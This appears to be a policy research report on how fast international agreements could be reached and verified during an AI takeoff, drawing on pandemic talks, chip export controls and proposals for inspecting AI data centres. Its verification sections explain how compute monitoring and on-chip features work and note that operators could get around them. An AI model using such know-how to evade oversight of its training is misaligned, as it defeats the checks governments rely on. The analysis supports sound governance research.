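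WTO members make such decisions by consensus, and they adopted this one on 17 June 2022. It covered only vaccine patents, and allowed developing countries, for five years, to authorise production without the patent holder's consent and export more of what they made. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to include tests and treatments, but they never agreed to include them.

The decision needed no ratification, so bargaining took up all 20 months. By June 2022 manufacturers were making more vaccine than countries were ordering, so the decision came too late to relieve the shortage that had prompted it.

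### What slowed the talks?

The longest disputes were about who would gain and who would pay. Many developing countries had waited months for vaccines while richer ones gave their citizens second and third doses. They now want a guarantee that they will get something in return for sharing pathogens. South Africa's delegate told WHO's assembly in May 2026 that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex". European countries with large drug companies fear that compulsory sharing would discourage research.

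The African countries proposed a system that would keep samples and data under the control of the country or region that supplied them. Manufacturers would need an access agreement with that country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) also describes a disagreement about how much bargaining power these countries have. Some negotiators think manufacturers could get the genetic data elsewhere. Pakistan replied that this was no substitute for timely, legal access that everyone can trace, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return.

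Technology transfer, meaning help for other countries' manufacturers to make the same products, caused a similar argument. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes how negotiators worked for more than 24 hours and broke off on the morning of 12 April 2025 with only this point in the main text unsettled. Some governments wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted a way to compel them in a crisis. Four days later the negotiators settled on a footnote saying that transfer "as mutually agreed" means "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", which is much closer to what the first group wanted. WHO's copy of the text records the time of agreement as 1:57 a.m. on 16 April (WHO, 2025).

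Negotiators of an AI agreement could face the same kind of dispute. Countries without leading AI companies might ask for access to the best systems, or a share of the profits, before agreeing to limit their own AI development.

The negotiators also wanted consensus, although WHO's constitution allows its assembly to adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote. When Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a vote in May 2025, the result was 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). That suggests governments had the votes to adopt at least this text without satisfying everyone. But they had a practical reason to avoid outvoting each other. The system needs both the countries where new diseases are likely to appear and those with large drug companies, and a country that lost the vote could decline to ratify.

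Urgency probably also faded. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, only 17 months into the talks and two years before the treaty was adopted. By September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush because the stakes were so high. But one of the agreement's original architects warned that month that the process could lose momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), and Clark had already said that "the longer it drags on, the harder it gets".

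Changes of government had mixed effects. The United States joined the consensus on the health-rule amendments in June 2024 under President Biden and rejected them 13 months later under President Trump. It also announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and took no part in the treaty talks from February. But Greenup and Morich report that some observers thought its absence, together with cuts to health funding, made the remaining delegations more constructive. Those delegations finished the main text within two months of their first session without the United States. They could go ahead because a pandemic treaty is still useful without the United States, which is much less true of an agreement on advanced AI.

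### Is COVID-19 a fair comparison for an AI takeoff?

COVID-19 killed around seven million people, according to UN Geneva (2025), and WHO estimates that include unreported deaths are at least twice as high. The slow treaty process that followed is weaker evidence than it may seem that an AI disaster would also fail to produce a quick treaty, because the Pandemic Agreement was never meant to end COVID-19. Governments could close borders, buy vaccines and treat patients without it. The 22 months before the mandate therefore show that a treaty was a low priority, not how fast governments could have started talks if they had needed a treaty to survive.

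The patent waiver is a better test. It was meant to help in the pandemic already under way, it needed no ratification, and its supporters proposed it within nine months of the declaration. It still took 20 months, and the agreed version was much narrower than the proposal. This suggests that the treaty's focus on future pandemics doesn't fully explain the delays. But governments may not always bargain this slowly in a crisis. Those that resisted the waiver already had vaccines for their own people, so they had less reason to hurry.

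COVAX and the waiver differed mainly in what they required of governments. Countries could contribute to COVAX and still buy as many doses as they liked for themselves, whereas the waiver required some of them to weaken rights that their companies valued. The Chernobyl notification treaty, which took effect in six months, also required little of governments beyond sharing information. Governments already had rules on reporting outbreaks when COVID-19 began, so the questions left for the new treaty were mostly harder.

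An AI takeoff would give governments a stronger reason to agree than COVID-19 did. A country could vaccinate its own population while the virus spread elsewhere, but it could not protect itself from a rival's AI system just by shutting down its own. However, the leading countries would also be risking more than the drug-company profits that the waiver threatened. COVID-19 does not show which pressure would be stronger, because neither the waiver nor the Pandemic Agreement required rivals to trust each other with their security.

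## How quickly did the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align chip export controls?

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands had similar rules in force less than 11 months later, which would fit into a 12-month takeoff. Unlike the pandemic talks, the controls mainly concerned national security. But the three countries are allies, and they were restricting a rival's technology rather than their own. The United States had also begun pressing the Dutch by 2019.

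### Why were three countries enough?

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they sell certain goods abroad. They work best when few countries make the goods, as with the machines that make advanced chips.

Chipmakers build circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. They use different machines to deposit materials, etch them away and check for defects. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

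Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, and the Dutch company ASML is the leading supplier. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lead in several other categories of chipmaking equipment. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, says in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that the American rules listed 11 types of equipment with no foreign substitute.

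CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The American rules gave Dutch and Japanese companies a reason to help, because American firms were leaving a large market in which it had been unattractive to compete with them. The United States therefore wanted its allies to stop their companies from replacing the American suppliers, and to restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines.

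The three countries still needed some help from others. Taiwan had publicly promised to help enforce part of the American rules, and CSIS thought Germany and South Korea would also have to join eventually. Germany makes important components for chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes some chipmaking equipment.

### How long did each step take?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls, released the American rules on 7 October 2022. The three governments never announced their agreement, but Swanson (2023) reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access* that they reached it on 27 January 2023. The later dates come from the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) and CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls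 on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, except the date of the Japanese draft, which comes from CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023).

| Step | Date | Days after the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States releases its rules | 7 October 2022 | 0 |
| Three governments reach an understanding | 27 January 2023 | 112 |
| Dutch minister announces controls | 8 March 2023 | 152 |
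| Japan publishes a draft for comment | 31 March 2023 | 175 |
| Japan issues its final rules | 23 May 2023 | 228 |
| Netherlands publishes its rules | 30 June 2023 | 266 |
| Japanese rules take effect | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| Dutch rules take effect | 1 September 2023 | 329 |

The governments took less than four months to reach an understanding and another seven to put it into effect. For most of the arms-control treaties, by contrast, negotiation took longer than ratification. Part of the seven months was a notice period, because Japan and the Netherlands each gave companies about two months between the final rules and the date they took effect.

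The process looks much slower if it is counted from 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China. From then, it took between 3 years 8 months and 4 years 8 months, longer than a 36-month takeoff. The 2019 dispute was a different negotiation, because it covered only the most advanced machines, but it meant that the Dutch and American governments had already settled the easiest part of the 2023 deal.

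American officials also consulted allies before October 2022. In 2021 a US government commission on AI recommended that the three countries align their licensing of EUV machines and immersion machines, the most capable type of DUV machine. The 329 days therefore cover only the last part of a longer effort.

### What made it quick?

None of the three governments needed a new law. The American government used powers Congress had given it in 2018. Japan's trade ministry revised an ordinance under an existing foreign exchange and trade law. ASML had expected the Dutch parliament to have to legislate, but the Dutch government used a ministerial order. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains that EU rules let member states add their own controls for reasons such as public security.

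The three governments also avoided forums where others had a veto. Governments normally coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that updates its lists by consensus. Russia is a member and had made clear that it would block changes. EU-wide controls would have needed unanimous support from the member states.

The three governments had no treaty to ratify and published no joint text. Some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding" because details remained unsettled. When the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls, neither named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with the United States. CSIS thought they probably hoped to avoid Chinese retaliation. The Japanese controls formally applied to every destination, but according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), exports to China needed individual approval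 while 42 other countries and regions got a simpler procedure.

Secrecy did not prevent retaliation altogether. China threatened both countries with consequences and announced limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, which Nordot described as apparent retaliation for the American restrictions. Secrecy would be even less useful for an AI agreement with inspections, because inspectors and companies would need to know exactly what it prohibited.

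American leverage helped too. The United States acted first, which showed that it would accept lost sales before asking its allies to do so. It also claimed authority over some foreign machines made with American technology. The Jordan Times reports that ASML had to ask Washington for licences for certain machines that the Dutch government did not yet restrict, so a Dutch refusal to cooperate would not have guaranteed ASML's sales. According to CSIS, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made Dutch leaders more confident in the United States and warier of China.

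### What did the delay and the gaps cost?

Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could before October 2022 because they expected restrictions. They kept buying while the allies wrote their rules and afterwards. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. These figures do not measure how many extra machines China bought, because its share would also rise if other customers bought less.

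The same article cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. If that is right, more than half of them arrived after the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts China's purchases of DUV machines from 2024 to early 2026 at over $13 billion. The gaps in the rules therefore seem to have mattered more than the 11 months it took to introduce them.

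The main gap in the controls was older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The first Dutch rules covered only some immersion DUV machines, and the Netherlands took another year to add more. Governments left many DUV machines unrestricted partly because they make ordinary chips for cars and household electronics. But SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, also uses DUV machines to produce AI processors for Huawei.

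Industry insiders told the newspaper that only about 40% of the chips on each SMIC wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs about twice as many wafers to get the same number of usable chips. An analyst at Bernstein, a broker, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot make their circuits any smaller with the tools they have. The controls seem to have slowed China's production of advanced chips without stopping it.

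Servicing was another gap. Customers can keep using their old machines after sales of new ones stop, and ASML's engineers help them maintain those machines and improve their performance. Production might suffer if the engineers left, but according to one lithography specialist, the machines would then probably pass to a Chinese company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work.

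Controls may also encourage China to make its own equipment. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. China was already subsidising its chip industry, so the controls probably explain only part of the increase.

### How have the rules changed since 2023?

The Dutch and Japanese governments have revised their rules several times.

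| In force | Country | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | More DUV lithography machines |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | New technical thresholds for equipment already controlled, and some new items |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan | Additional chip-testing equipment, photomasks and other tools |
| October 2025 | Japan | Overhaul of the supplementary export controls |
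| 14 February 2026 | Japan | Equipment containing certain reprogrammable chips |

METI, the Japanese ministry, changed the thresholds partly to keep a level playing field with other countries, according to its slides, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024). METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) gives the start date for the May 2025 controls, and Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025) lists the main items. Hamamoto (2026), a consultant who tracks the Japanese rules, describes the last two changes and had found no newer amendment by 6 November 2026.

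The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) announced the first Dutch expansion one day before it took effect. A government can evidently introduce rules almost immediately once it has drafted them. Japan gave two months' notice of its 2024 changes, as it had in 2023. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025) announced the second Dutch expansion in January, about eleven weeks before it took effect. All the Dutch controls require licences, which officials consider case by case, so they are not a complete ban.

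American policy has been less consistent. On 30 September 2025 the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its controls to companies connected with Chinese and other firms on its restricted lists. It suspended the rule on 10 November, 41 days later. In return, China suspended restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in many high-tech products, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months, from November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

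Congress has moved towards tighter controls on equipment. The proposed MATCH Act would cover all immersion DUV machines and press allies to adopt equivalent rules. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes a Senate version that allows 150 days for diplomacy, with a possible 90-day extension. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would, under certain conditions, have to impose restrictions on foreign suppliers itself. Even the extended limit of 240 days is shorter than the 329 days the original alignment took.

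*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 18 November that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. A week later, the Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that he wanted to make sure the bill did not pass. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by amuse on X, also objects that a fixed standard would leave the president less room to bargain with allies. Supporters can point to the machines China bought while the existing rules had gaps.

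By December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century, but the bill was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had softened the section on servicing, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The three governments had therefore still not fully aligned their controls more than four years after the first American rules.

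### Could rivals reach a similar agreement?

The chip controls are good evidence that a few allies can restrict a rival's access to technology within a year if they already have the necessary laws. A repeat might go faster. If governments reached an understanding in 112 days and had their rules ready to take effect the next day, they could finish just within a four-month takeoff.

An agreement between the United States and China to limit their own AI development would be much harder to reach. The Netherlands and Japan gave up sales to China, but both could expect to benefit if China's armed forces had fewer advanced chips. The United States and China would each give up capabilities they wanted for themselves. Each would also have less leverage over the other than the United States had over the Netherlands.

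The allies also had less need to inspect one another. Lithography machines are large, come from only a few companies, and need a licence and regular servicing, so if one ally allowed too many sales, the others would have a good chance of noticing. A few extra machines also would not immediately put them in danger. A secret AI training run could be much harder to detect, and missing one could be more dangerous.

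The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is closer to an agreement between rivals. Within six weeks of the rule's publication, the United States and China each held back a measure against the other. But both measures were trade restrictions, so each country could quickly see if the other reinstated its measure, and neither had to stop developing anything.

Equipment controls would also be a slow way to limit AI once a takeoff had begun. They affect how many chips a country can make in future, but factories can keep using the machines they already have, and data centres can keep using their chips. New controls might therefore have little effect during a takeoff of 18 months or less. Controls already in place could help more, for example by making it harder for countries outside a US–Chinese agreement to build up their own supply of AI chips.

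## How long would it take to verify limits on AI computing?

Governments could find and visit the largest AI data centres within weeks if they let each other in. Equipment that checks what the chips are computing would probably take at least a year or two to develop, plus time to install. Building verification features into new chips would take longer. These figures are mostly engineers' estimates, because no agreement yet lets rival governments try such equipment in each other's data centres.

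### What would inspectors have to check?

Companies train and run their most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips at a time. An agreement might limit how much computing goes into training a new model but let companies keep using the models they already have. To enforce it, governments would need to know where the chips are, whether they are running and what they are computing. The last is the hardest to establish because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

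In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in full. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Their draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

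*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing is what the operator says it is, and that no large undeclared computing is taking place, either in known data centres or elsewhere. The working paper, mainly by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet gone through formal peer review. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

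Inspectors would need nearly complete records of computing time to rule out undeclared use. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need two years to reach the banned level, or about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Inspectors would have to account for about 96% of that time to be sure no banned run had taken place, or 99.6% in a data centre ten times as large. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, one banned missile was enough to prove a violation.

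### Which checks could start first?

Governments can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. Epoch AI, a research institute, already publishes a map of them based on satellite images and building permits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) says the map records when site work starts, when a site first draws power and when it reaches one gigawatt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check, because permits and company statements are not enough on their own. However, satellite images do not show what the chips inside a data centre are doing.

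Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate large data centres in days or weeks, and could probably track sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to track. Governments would have to find the smaller sites through compulsory declarations, chipmakers' sales records and domestic investigations.

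The draft agreement gives each government 120 days after entry into force to list every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips and gather them in monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would then update the list every 90 days. Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged version, with 10 days for clusters of more than 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those of more than 10,000.

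These deadlines are the drafters' best guesses. Most states missed the declaration deadline under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so some governments would probably be late. Even if they all met the 120-day deadline, it would take up almost all of a four-month takeoff.

Physical inspections of data centres need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), another MIRI report, concludes that they could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. The IAEA already does something similar at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

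But "immediately" assumes that governments have already granted access and trained inspectors. The quick first inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention also depended on earlier preparation.

Governments could also interview AI researchers and protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and close to ready. They are less sure how well the methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever is responsible.

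### How would added monitoring equipment work?

Inspectors could learn what chips are computing by attaching equipment to existing data centres. The difficulty is doing so without giving a rival government access to a company's models or its customers' data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, proposes the following process:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data that passes between the chips.
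2. Inspectors receive only a short code calculated from each record. If the operator later changed the record, it would no longer match the code.
3. The operator keeps the full records inside the data centre.
4. Inspectors choose a random sample of records. A computer with no outside connection compares them with the codes and repeats the original calculations.
5. The inspectors learn only what the two governments agreed to disclose, such as whether the work was permitted.

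Inspectors would need to check only a sample of computing jobs. If they tested a random 1% of all jobs, and a forbidden project involved 500 jobs, they would have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of testing at least one of the project's jobs. This assumes that the records are complete and that the test always recognises forbidden work.

Cankaya argues that inspections need not be perfect to deter a government that wants to cheat in secret. They need to satisfy only

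chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

This condition would be harder to meet in a takeoff if a government thought that cheating could give it a permanent lead.

Before installing the equipment, both sides would have to test its security. The data centre's owner would worry that the equipment might leak secrets, and the inspecting government would worry that the owner might tamper with it. Neither would trust chips made by the other. Cankaya proposes having several simple devices from different suppliers perform the same calculation and comparing the results, with guards or cameras watching the equipment.

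They would also need to learn how often the system raises false alarms. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of jobs a day. If just one check in 100,000 raised a false alarm, a million checks would produce ten. Governments would need an agreed way to tell faults from violations, or the agreement could break down over technical errors.

### How long would it take to develop and install?

The published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different stages of the work. One estimate, for monitoring technology, comes from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation in *AI 2040* that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The estimate appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander. Another comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report that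 made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics.

| Source | Stage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Deploying equipment made from existing parts | Weeks or months |
| Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten | Getting monitoring technology ready | 1–2 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Designing and testing one kind of secure add-on processor, before installation | Under 2 years |
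| Scher and colleagues | Retrofitting existing chips, once the technology exists and governments are tracking the chips | 1–2 years |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Verifying rules on AI in data centres | "Within a few years", with serious effort |

Plan A estimates that getting the technology ready would take one to two years, and Scher and colleagues estimate that adding it to chips afterwards would take one to two years. If the stages followed one another, they would take two to four years. That is too long for an 18-month takeoff, and it would fit into a 36-month one only if the work went fairly well. Devices that clip onto network cables might be quicker to install than the chip retrofits Scher and colleagues considered.

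Cankaya's much shorter figure is a design requirement, and the full system has not yet been tested in a laboratory. The draft invites experts to point out its mistakes.

Most of these estimates also come from people who want an agreement. Alexander wrote part of Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology. Baker and colleagues, who are more cautious, think states could eventually verify compliance, but warn that operators could probably get around both added devices and built-in chip features until much more research is done.

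There is little sign of a full-scale demonstration. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was recommending that government and industry set up hardware test sites and build a "fully verifiable data center". This suggests nobody had yet built one.

### What about features built into chips?

Chipmakers could instead build monitoring into the chips. A chip might keep a secure log of its work, or prove roughly where it is by replying to servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. Some security features are already common. For example, Nvidia sells chips that can hide a customer's data from the data centre's operator. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced government.

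Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) that stronger features would take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be ready within months. Producing new chips with these features might take another four years, so the two stages would take six to nine years if they did not overlap. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the estimate.

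Even after the first such chips went on sale, most of the world's AI chips would lack the feature for some time. Suppose, optimistically, that every new chip has it from month 24 and that nobody retires any old chips. The share of computing power it covers would then be

covered share = 1 − 2^(−months since month 24 ÷ months for installed computing power to double)

| Installed computing power doubles every | Covered at month 30 | Covered at month 36 | 90% covered |
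|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 75% | Month 44 |
| 12 months | 29% | 50% | Month 64 |
| 24 months | 16% | 29% | Month 104 |

Coverage would rise faster if companies retired old chips. The lower rows show that it would rise more slowly if an agreement slowed chip production.

The percentages may also make the situation look better than it is. In the first row, the uncovered share falls to 25% by month 36, but the uncovered chips are the same ones that existed in month 24 and can do as much computing as before. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so governments would still have to find the old ones.

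If chipmakers started work only when a takeoff began, an 18-month takeoff would end six months before the first of these chips went on sale. Built-in features are therefore useful mainly as preparation for a later takeoff.

### Could governments switch off or gather chips instead?

A shutdown could start long before monitoring equipment was ready, because inspectors do not need to know what a chip is computing if it is switched off. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, operators must turn off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. But companies could not use those chips for anything, including permitted services.

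A less drastic option is to slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange much more data to train a model than to run one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Companies could still run text models efficiently but could not easily combine the groups for a large training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, along with inspectors on site. The limits would have to change if training methods changed.

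Gathering chips in fewer places would make inspections and shutdowns easier. Under the draft, large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to monitored sites and use them remotely, as many companies already do with rented computing power.

The 120-day deadline is realistic only if existing data centres have enough space and electricity. According to GlobeSt, the large sites on Epoch's map take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Smaller buildings might be quicker to build, but governments could not count on new ones being ready during a 12-month takeoff.

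Gathering chips does not by itself show what they are computing. It also makes them easier for another country to disable. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it would deter violations, but a government that feared an attack might see it as a reason to refuse.

### What could verification miss?

Some chips would probably remain unaccounted for. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That leaves a large margin for error, but the margin depends on how quickly AI algorithms improve.

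Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing, so a fixed limit would become less effective over time. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. It could fall much faster during a takeoff. If software kept improving at Forethought's median initial rate throughout the 120 days that governments had to list their chips, it would become more than a thousand times as efficient.

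Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research for this reason. They also want an agreement in force before AI can automate AI research.

If AI systems can already do that research, limiting training is no longer enough, because a company could make progress by running the models it has. Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary use, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting the training of a new model. In August 2025 they thought existing systems did not obviously pose this problem. That judgement may be out of date, given the productivity gains Anthropic's engineers have since reported.

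## How has international AI governance moved since 2023 compared with AI capabilities?

Since November 2023, governments have issued declarations at four AI summits, created two UN bodies and written a treaty on AI. None of them limits how capable an AI system may be. In roughly the same period, the length of software tasks that leading AI models could complete rose from a few minutes to at least 16 hours. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents 34 months after their leaders first agreed to discuss AI risks, and there is no public sign that the channel works yet.

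### What have governments agreed?

| Step | Date | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, UK | November 2023 | Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognise that the most capable models could cause serious harm |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | Declaration | Governments promise to cooperate on safety, and 16 companies make voluntary commitments |
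| Council of Europe convention on AI | Adopted May 2024, opened for signature September 2024 | Binding rule, for states that ratify it | Uses of AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | Declaration | About 60 countries support open and inclusive AI; the United States and the UK do not sign |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Created August 2025 | Body | 40 experts assess the evidence |
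| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025 | Body | A forum for governments, with its first full meeting scheduled for July 2026 |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | Declaration | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, support secure and trustworthy AI |

The gaps between the summits have grown from about six months to nine and then twelve. The first summit, at Bletchley, was about the dangers of the most capable models, while those in Paris and New Delhi focused more on investment and on who benefits from AI.

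The only binding text is a convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Negotiations began in April 2022 and took just over two years, which is quick compared with most of the environmental treaties. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, and then a waiting period of at least three months. It was still not in force in September 2025, a year after it opened for signature and 3 years and 5 months after talks began, which is already longer than a 36-month takeoff.

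The convention would have been little help in a takeoff even if countries had ratified it faster. It exempts national security activities and excludes national defence and most research and development, so a company could train a dangerous model without breaking it.

The two UN bodies can only advise. Governments called for both in September 2024, took 11 months to agree on how they would work, and appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China wants the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance but says it will also keep talking to Washington.

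### How did the United States and China agree on a channel?

| Step | Date | Months after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree in Woodside, California, to hold talks on AI | November 2023 | 0 |
| Officials meet in Geneva | May 2024 | 6 |
| Leaders agree in Lima to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons | November 2024 | 12 |
| Officials explore reviving the talks | May 2026 | 30 |
| Leaders agree on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | September 2026 | 34 |
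| Leaders meet in Shenzhen | November 2026 | 36 |

The Geneva talks went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap. The chip controls of 2022 probably added to that suspicion.

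The two leaders still reached an understanding in Lima that November, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably an easy promise, since neither government had much reason to want a machine to decide. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested.

The administration's attitude changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. The model alarmed American and Chinese officials, who discussed reviving the talks before President Trump visited Beijing in May. At the time, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance. The two governments agreed to a dialogue about four months later.

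China's commerce ministry said the first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", and promises another exchange "by November", while the Chinese one says "in November".

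Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Placing the dialogue within the trade talks saved time because the trade officials already meet regularly. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the discussion of AI safety, much as export controls took over the meeting in Geneva.

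### Did the November round take place?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

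Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, so at least his public position had changed. But at the same summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

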